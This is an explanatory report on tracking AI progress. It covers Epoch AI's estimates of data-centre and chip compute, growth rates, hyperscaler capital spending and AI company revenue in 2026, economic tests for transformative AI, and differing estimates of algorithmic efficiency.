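A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that draw 1 kilowatt each would hold about 57,500 chips, assuming an overhead factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for many servers. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match their peak speed. An H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If these chips were 2.5 times as fast, the site would have about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

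Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its researchers tuned the cooling model on some of the same data they used to check it, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders can't fully check such judgements. A rival model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

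### Counting chips from company accounts

A separate Epoch AI dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, starts from sales. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google's supplier Broadcom and other vendors have delivered, using their financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and then assigns the chips to owners. For most figures, it gives a range by running the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles.

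OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent most of them from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so ownership figures attribute the rented compute to those companies. The figures also leave out smuggled chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

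The two datasets are only a partial check on each other, because when the researchers don't know which chips a data centre contains, they infer the type from what the company bought a quarter earlier. In those cases, any agreement between the data-centre figures and the sales figures is partly a result of that inference.

Changes in coverage also make growth hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 US sites with about 15% of delivered compute in November 2025. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This wider coverage would have raised the database's total steeply over that year even if nobody had built anything. Chip sales or the largest single site, which researchers are unlikely to overlook, give a better measure of growth.

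### The largest sites, and a test of the projections

In late November 2026 the 96 sites that Epoch AI covered had a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. These were the largest by compute:

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
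| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | below 473 MW | 637,000 |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third by compute. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 times as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as New Carlisle, so comparing sites by power alone can mislead when companies use different chips. Sites outside the United States are smaller. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

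The hardware formula can be used to estimate how large a training run Colossus 2 could support. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would perform about 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is fifteen times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, which SpaceXAI (then called xAI) released in July 2025 and which had the largest training run in Epoch AI's records. The site's total is an upper bound for a single run, because a data centre can run many jobs at once, and Epoch AI warns against assuming that one training run uses a whole site.

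Epoch AI also attaches dates to its projections, so anyone can test them. In June 2026 it expected six sites to have more than 700,000 H100-equivalents by late November. Four of them appear in the table above, all close to the projected size. Meta's Prometheus, projected at 1 million by October, and a site in Cedar Rapids, projected at 990,000 by mid-November, are missing. The June data had put Prometheus at 760,000 in May, enough for fifth place, so Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate or redrawn the site's boundaries. Google's Pryor site reached twice the size shown in June, when the data listed no further expansion there. Even five months ahead, the projections matched the overall scale well but not every site.

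### How fast each quantity is growing

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5x | 5 months | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4x | 6 months | 2023–2025 |
| Compute of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| AI compute sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Power of the largest data centre | 2.3x | 10 months | since mid-2024 |

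All five figures come from Epoch AI. They resemble an earlier result for single systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, and attributed this to annual growth of 1.6x in the number of chips and 1.6x in performance per chip, which multiply to about 2.6x.

The growth rates in the table can't all continue for long. If the largest training run grows 5x a year while chip sales grow 2.5x, the run will use twice as large a share of new chips each year, unless developers train for longer or use the chips more efficiently. Chip sales limit how long training compute can keep growing at its historical pace, so they are a better early warning of a slowdown than training compute itself.

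Epoch AI calculates that the compute added each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown only about 2.5x a year since then. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Data from a single quarter can also suggest faster growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the total compute of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Broadcom sold about 65% more chips and moved to a faster type.

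A change in growth appears in new sales before it appears in the installed total. Suppose that vendors sell 1 unit of compute in one year and 6 in the next, and that sales then grow 2.5x a year, to 15 and 37.5. The installed total goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. It still grows 3.1x in the first year of slower sales growth and 2.7x in the second, so an analyst who watched only the total would notice the slowdown late.

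Developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a while if they take a larger share of it. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the total supply at over 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers in December 2025 that add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 40% of the total. Even if these developers took every AI chip, their share would grow only 2.5-fold. OpenAI already plans for somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, compared with about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025.

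### Why training compute has weakened as an indicator

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The website *Power & grid demand*, which republishes Epoch AI's estimates, lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25. GPT-5 thus probably used about a sixth as much computing power, a difference too large for the usual twofold error to explain. Yet Epoch AI counted GPT-5 as a major leap on benchmarks over the previous generation, GPT-4. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text, and applied it to a smaller model.

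The training compute of OpenAI's newest model fell in the same year that the company's total compute more than quadrupled, from about 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Training compute fell because OpenAI had changed how it used its chips. An analyst who tracked only the newest model would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's computing power had shrunk sharply.

Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments and only a small part to final training runs. In March 2026, it found that final runs take a minority of research compute at other companies too, using evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares. A company can therefore double its research effort without doing a larger training run for any model it releases.

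Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate. In this form of post-training, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training on a token. Developers rarely publish how many tokens their models generated, so outsiders can miss much of the compute even if they know the sizes of the model and its training text.

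Inference, or running a finished model, also takes a large share of compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research by 2025, whereas research had taken more than half in 2024. Reasoning models use some of that inference compute to improve their answers, so two models with equal training compute can perform very differently.

The remaining problem is that developers may keep training runs secret. Fivefold growth from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. If no such run is publicly reported, the trend may have slowed or a developer may not have disclosed its run, and the public record alone isn't enough to tell which.

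Total compute per developer is a better indicator than the largest training run, but the data are incomplete. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years in terms of electrical power. For the others, Epoch AI relies more on indirect evidence, and its ranges are wide. Its median estimate for Google DeepMind in December 2025 is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million, so outsiders can't be sure whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. The totals also include compute used to serve customers, so measuring the growth of research compute requires an estimate of how each developer divides its total between the two.

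### Peak speed and usable compute

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical peak speed. Well-tuned training runs typically reach about 35% to 50% of that peak, and poorly tuned ones may reach only 10% to 20%. Counts in H100-equivalents therefore overstate the compute developers can use, often by a factor of two or more.

Growth in peak compute misstates growth in usable compute only when utilisation changes. If utilisation stays at 40%, the two grow at the same rate. But if peak compute doubles while utilisation falls from 40% to 20%, usable compute does not grow at all.

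Peak speed may overstate how much usable compute exists while understating how fast it is growing. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so the speed of its memory and of its links to other chips often matters more than the speed of its arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that takes memory and communication between chips into account. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, as measured by this index, grew 4.6x in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6x.

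Another remedy is to track memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped by that type's bandwidth. But the estimate covers only high-bandwidth memory, so some newer chips, which store data on the processor itself, would count as zero however fast they were. Some hardware specialists therefore want to replace the single trend line with a separate growth model for each type of chip, based on whatever currently limits its design, manufacture or use in data centres.

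Separate models would probably reveal a breakthrough in an unusual chip sooner, but they would need many more inputs, some known only to the chips' owners, and their results would be hard to add together. H100-equivalents are adequate for tracking total supply as long as most AI chips remain broadly similar to Nvidia's. An index of inference performance would be better for estimating how many AI agents the world could run.

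## What do spending and revenue reveal, and how early?

Spending changes before computing power does, and revenue changes after capability does. Share and bond prices move before either spending or revenue because investors trade on what they expect, but prices also move for many reasons unrelated to AI progress.

### Four financial series

| Series | What it measures | How often it appears | Who audits it | How it can mislead |
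|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Purchases of long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips | Quarterly, with plans for the year | Auditors check yearly accounts; nobody audits plans | Includes warehouses and offices; higher prices raise it without adding compute |
| Research spending | Salaries, computing and other costs of developing products | Quarterly for listed companies, rarely for private ones | Auditors, yearly | Mixes AI with other research; rises when staff receive more shares |
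| Revenue | What customers pay | Quarterly for listed companies; run rates at irregular intervals | Auditors check booked revenue; nobody audits run rates | Changes with prices and market share as well as capability |
| Market prices | What investors pay for shares and bonds | Continuously | Nobody, though the trades are public | React to elections, inflation and borrowing costs |

Research spending would be the most relevant of the four if companies broke it down. Anthropic's largest cost in the first half of 2026 was compute and infrastructure, at $8.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, but that total doesn't show how much computing went into research and how much into serving customers. Reported spending also depends on whether a developer rents or buys its chips. Rent counts as a cost at once, while the cost of purchased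 chips is spread over several years, so a developer that switched from renting to buying could seem to cut research spending while its experiments grew.

### Capital spending in 2026

The four largest cloud and data-centre companies spent about $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Fitzgerald (2026) tracked how their spending plans for the year changed in *Follow the CAPEX*.

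| Company | Spent, third quarter | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | over $50bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $35bn | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | about $207bn | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

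The growth rate depends on how spending is defined. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' quarterly spending at 84% above a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle, counts only purchases of property and equipment, and finds that spending more than doubled, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from long leases, which only some counts include. An analyst can use either definition but shouldn't switch between them.

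Spending also grows more slowly than the compute it buys. Epoch AI estimates that compute sales grow 2.5x a year. Spending grows 1.84x, which implies that each dollar bought about 36% more compute than a year before. The comparison is rough, because the spending includes buildings and the compute sales include chips sold to other buyers.

Plans for 2027 point to further but slower growth. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is 57% above the upper end of the four companies' plans for 2026, but the like-for-like increase would be smaller if the bank's figure covers more companies. SpaceX plans a much steeper rise, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

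### From announcement to working compute

Announced spending can add working compute within months if it buys chips for a finished building, but only after several years if the company has to build the site first. Companies that announce equal budgets may therefore add compute at very different times, depending on how much of the money goes to chips.

Long-term contracts are an earlier but less certain indicator. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, almost entirely for computing capacity, total about $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only $69.8 billion, or 8%, falls due within twelve months. The rest reflects what Anthropic expects to need, and the company could try to renegotiate the contracts if demand fell short.

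A company may cut its budget because supply is late, not because demand is weaker. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The cut is evidence that compute will arrive later than planned.

### Did the fall in AI shares change any plans?

AI shares began to fall soon after the Nasdaq composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. They fell faster in early November, after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a 4.4% drop in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. By 25 November an index of chip makers had fallen more than 43% since June, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*.

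None of the four companies is known to have cut its capital spending by 4 December in response to the fall in share prices. Their latest formal plans date from late October, when share prices were already dropping but the worst of the fall was still to come. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled that they would keep spending. Dell, which sells AI servers, raised its revenue forecast for the third time that year during the November rout. *Amazon Shares Dip Nearly 2% as AI Sell-Off Spreads to Big Tech* (International Business Times) reported that Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible debt in early December. The next company results, around the start of February 2027, will be a better test of whether the fall has led the companies to cut spending.

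The fall in share prices could still affect spending by making it more expensive to raise money. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion from operations but spent $556.9 billion on capital assets, according to a Reuters analysis relayed in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Companies can ignore a falling share price for some time if they pay for data centres out of their own cash, but not if they need to borrow or sell shares.

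The strain is most visible among smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The yield on one such company's bonds, CoreWeave's, rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. OpenAI, which is unlisted, shrank its latest funding round. An analyst looking for an early cut in construction should therefore watch indebted companies before Microsoft, which still covered its spending from its own cash.

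In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data-centre operator to announce a spending cut within six months. That forecast can be checked in May 2027, but share prices alone are a noisy guide to whether it will come true. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, and its shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. Eight days later they were at about $120, 45% above the offer price, although nothing comparable had happened to the company's chips or models.

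### Run rate and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a stated period under accounting rules. A run rate scales up a recent period to a full year, usually by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. If revenue grows steadily by a factor g each year, then

run rate at year-end ÷ revenue booked that year = ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g)

When revenue grows 3x a year, the run rate is about 1.6 times the past year's revenue, and at 10x it is about 2.6 times. A company growing 10x a year can therefore correctly report a run rate of $26 billion after a year with $10 billion in revenue.

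Until October 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's revenue mostly from run rates and press reports. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, then gave booked revenue of $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025. An amended version added the third quarter of 2026. Outsiders can now use these accounts to check the earlier figures, several of which appear in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

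| Earlier figure | Later accounts |
|---|---|
| Run rate of $14bn in February 2026 | First-quarter revenue of about $4.7bn, or $19bn a year |
| Run rate of $47bn in May 2026 | Second-quarter revenue of about $11.5bn, or $46bn a year |
| Projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9bn | About $11.5bn |
| Projected second-quarter operating profit of $559m | $974m |

The quarterly revenue figures follow from the half-year total and the reported growth between quarters. The May run rate is close to its quarter's average. The February run rate is below its quarter's average, as one would expect if revenue rose steeply in March. Anthropic's run rates were thus accurate measures of its revenue pace at the time, though the February rate was three times its total 2025 revenue.

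Anthropic's prospectus also reports a net loss that could badly mislead readers. The loss was $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes convertible into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million.

OpenAI's figures are harder to check. It booked about $10 billion in the third quarter and had annualized revenue of $50 billion in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The two figures are compatible because revenue was growing quickly. Four quarters like the third would bring in only $40 billion, but revenue had grown by about 50% from the previous quarter, and steady growth at that pace would put the run rate at the end of September at about $49 billion.

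By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, attributes the stall largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Run rates can reveal a slowdown early, and this one became public within days of the month's end, weeks before any quarterly accounts could show it. But the figure came from unnamed people, and OpenAI's measure combines current subscriptions with a projection of recent usage, so it may not be comparable to another company's run rate.

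### Revenue as a signal of capability

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Training a model to do well on a test is easier than persuading thousands of companies to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also treats revenue as a sign of AI progress. Its scenario describes the revenue and technical progress of a fictional leading developer, so readers can compare both with real companies' results.

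Todd estimated that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x. He asked whether Anthropic, once it had overtaken OpenAI, would slow to OpenAI's rate or keep up its pace, which would suggest faster progress across the industry.

The accounts show that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, which is about 4.7x a year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew at almost the same rate, close to the 2025 trend and well below 8x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. One quarter is too short to settle whether revenue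 had moved to a lasting 10x trend, but this one is evidence against it.

Revenue can change without any change in capability. It can rise because a developer wins customers from a rival, raises prices or sells advertising, which already brings OpenAI $3 billion a year. A shortage of chips to serve paying customers can hold revenue down, as can falling AI prices, even while use grows rapidly. Anthropic's revenue can change especially quickly because most customers pay according to use and five of them provide about a quarter of the total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A single company's revenue is therefore mainly evidence of how its models compare with those of competitors, while the industry's total revenue is better evidence of what AI can do.

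Such trends also have a ceiling. Suppose a company earns $65 billion a year, slightly less than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and grows tenfold annually. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so

years to reach world output = log₁₀ (120,000 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.3

After two years the company would earn $6.5 trillion, and after three $65 trillion. If its revenue grew 4.7x a year instead, it would reach world output in just under five years. Either revenue growth slows sharply before then, or AI makes the world economy grow at an unprecedented rate. Because revenue growth has to slow in nearly every scenario, a fall from 10x to 5x a year is only weak evidence that capability has stalled.

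### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Even very high AI revenue would not show whether AI is changing how fast the whole economy can grow. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to test this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which ever cheaper computing makes economic growth accelerate without limit.

In his analysis the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. On the demand side, consumers would have to spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these became cheaper. On the supply side, companies would have to replace workers with machines and software so easily that capital took a growing share of income. In a standard model of production

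capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily companies replace labour with capital. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker grows tenfold. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to 51%. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 27%, because the scarce input, labour, becomes more valuable. Only when σ is above 1 can the accumulation of machines make labour ever less of a limit on growth.

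Nordhaus compared such predictions with economic data, mostly from the United States:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Met? |
|---|---|
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes |
| Consumers shift spending towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
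| Wage growth accelerates | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The two positive results are also weaker evidence than the negative ones, because companies with little competition can raise capital's share of income without automating anything.

His data predate today's language models, so they can't show whether these models have changed the trends he tested. Anyone can repeat the tests as new national accounts appear, but they are useful for confirming an economic transformation and poor at giving early warning of one. A company has to adopt AI and reorganise its work before productivity rises, and statisticians then need several years of data to distinguish a new trend from a good year.

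### The argument from real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, look for an earlier signal in bond markets. A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. They argue that it should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. In a simple version of the standard model

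real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and much later. Take impatience of 1%, γ = 1 and growth of 2%, which gives a rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. An investor certain that this would happen in 20 years should expect rates over the next 30 years to average about 12%.

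When the three economists first published the argument in January 2023, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2%. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They also showed that countries where forecasters expected faster growth tended to have higher real rates, as the theory implies. Share prices are a less suitable indicator because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

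Critics object that investors may not have thought about the possibility, in which case low rates reflect inattention rather than a considered forecast. They also point out that someone who expects extinction can't collect on a bet after it happens. The economists reply that such a person could bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors came to agree, well before the event. That works only if the others change their minds in time, and the bet is expensive to hold for years.

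The theory may also be wrong about how people prepare for AI. A worker who expects to lose her job to a machine has good reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the standard theory, this means that investors came to see extreme growth or catastrophe as less likely, which is a surprising response to impressive new AI models. It could also mean that the theory leaves out something important, such as saving out of fear.

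By late 2026, a rise in yields would also be hard to interpret. Borrowing costs were rising that autumn, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) noted, but inflation had also increased and technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Both can raise yields even if no one expects transformative AI. Low real rates are therefore moderate evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but high rates would be weak evidence that they do until analysts had ruled out the ordinary causes.

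### Does spending cause progress or only record belief?

Sceptics object that capital spending measures what executives and investors believe about AI, and that similar beliefs have led to large losses before. In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many relied on the claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, or grew about 12.5x a year. Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. After three years, the two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 250. When the boom ended, most of the fibre lay unused and several large builders, including WorldCom, went bankrupt.

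Some features of that boom have returned. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to their customers. In 2026 Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic, a buyer of AI chips and computing capacity, alongside its share sale. Companies' accounts also overlap. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), about as much as OpenAI earned from all its own customers. An analyst who treated OpenAI's spending, Microsoft's revenue and Microsoft's data centres as three separate signs of demand would count much of the same money three times.

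The usual reply is that spending on AI causes progress as well as reflecting belief in it. The money buys chips, which researchers use to run experiments and train models, whether or not the investors ever earn a profit. A telecoms company that laid too much cable did not make people send more data over it, but a developer with more chips can build a better product.

The reply is sound for capability over the next year or two, since chips already paid for will run even if their owner loses money. It is a much weaker defence of longer forecasts, because spending at this scale can continue only if customers eventually cover it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together booked about $27 billion in revenue, while the four largest data-centre companies spent about $207 billion. The gap shows how much of the construction still depends on future revenue, though it doesn't measure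 the data-centre companies' losses, since they have other customers and uses for their data centres.

A collapse would also leave less behind than the telecoms bust did. Fibre laid in 1999 could carry traffic for decades, and new owners bought it cheaply and used it as demand caught up. But AI chips become outdated within a few years. If spending stopped, developers could train on existing chips for a while, perhaps at lower rents, but total computing power would soon stop growing and then shrink as old chips wore out.

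## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving, and why do estimates differ?

Better methods could keep improving AI for a while even if computing power stopped growing, so forecasters need to know how fast the methods improve. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. Poor data explain part of the spread, but the estimates also measure different things. The highest ones measure how quickly developers match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching a new one.

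Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach a fixed capability, whether because of better algorithms or better training data. Anson Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress" in the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

### Four ways to measure efficiency

The most direct method is to measure how little compute newer methods need to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019, matching its accuracy took 44x less compute, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. The comparison is straightforward because the target is fixed, but it covers only one task.

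*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that changes in recipes for building models and in training text together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year. Patel and Han took a published recipe and a published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small language models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

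Retraining is expensive, so most researchers instead fit a scaling law, a formula that relates capability to training compute, to models that already exist. In simplified form, with a term for time:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute. The term b covers everything else, so it rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, then

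yearly efficiency gain = exp(Δb ÷ k)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Both methods share the weakness that any mistake in k, and anything the formula leaves out, ends up in b as apparent progress.

In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied a version of this method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which later work rounds to 3x. Updated data widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language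 Model Development?*, 2026) fitted a similar formula to 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found a gain of 7.5x shared by all developers, or roughly 3.5x a year.

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to cover many years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 of them into one capability score, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper estimated k, the score gained for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, by comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same methods throughout a generation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b, the part of the score not explained by compute, rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year. But the estimate of k rests on only twelve models. Using Llama 2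 alone gives 4x a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

A common scale also allows a simpler method that doesn't need k. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several score levels on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. For 2023 to 2025, the median estimate across levels was a 16x efficiency gain per year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

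None of these methods shows which innovations produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated this with ablation experiments, changing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2x. Together they improved it by 7.9x, while multiplying their individual gains gives 21.7x, so combining separately measured gains can exaggerate their total effect.

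### What the gap means

| Estimate | Models and period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | – |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small ones | 2.1x | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
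| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5x | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable language models up to 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x |
| MIRI | Language models with the least compute for their level, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (forecast for the next year) |

The narrow range for Patel and Han reflects variation between their own training runs, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger.

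Differences between these rates compound quickly. Suppose that a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today:

| Gain per year | Gain after three years | Compute then needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27x | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6x | 216x | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60x | 216,000x | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

In the last case, a single chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second could complete the run in about 32 hours at 40% utilisation. This implausible result suggests that 60x a year describes a burst of progress soon after a capability first appears, so it is a poor rate to extend over several years.

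The choice of rate also matters for regulation. Some proposals would restrict training runs above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve, and that developers might eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability after someone has reached it. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the most advanced developers reach new capabilities. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the capability to be matched already exists. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to produce today's best model, and nobody has run that experiment.

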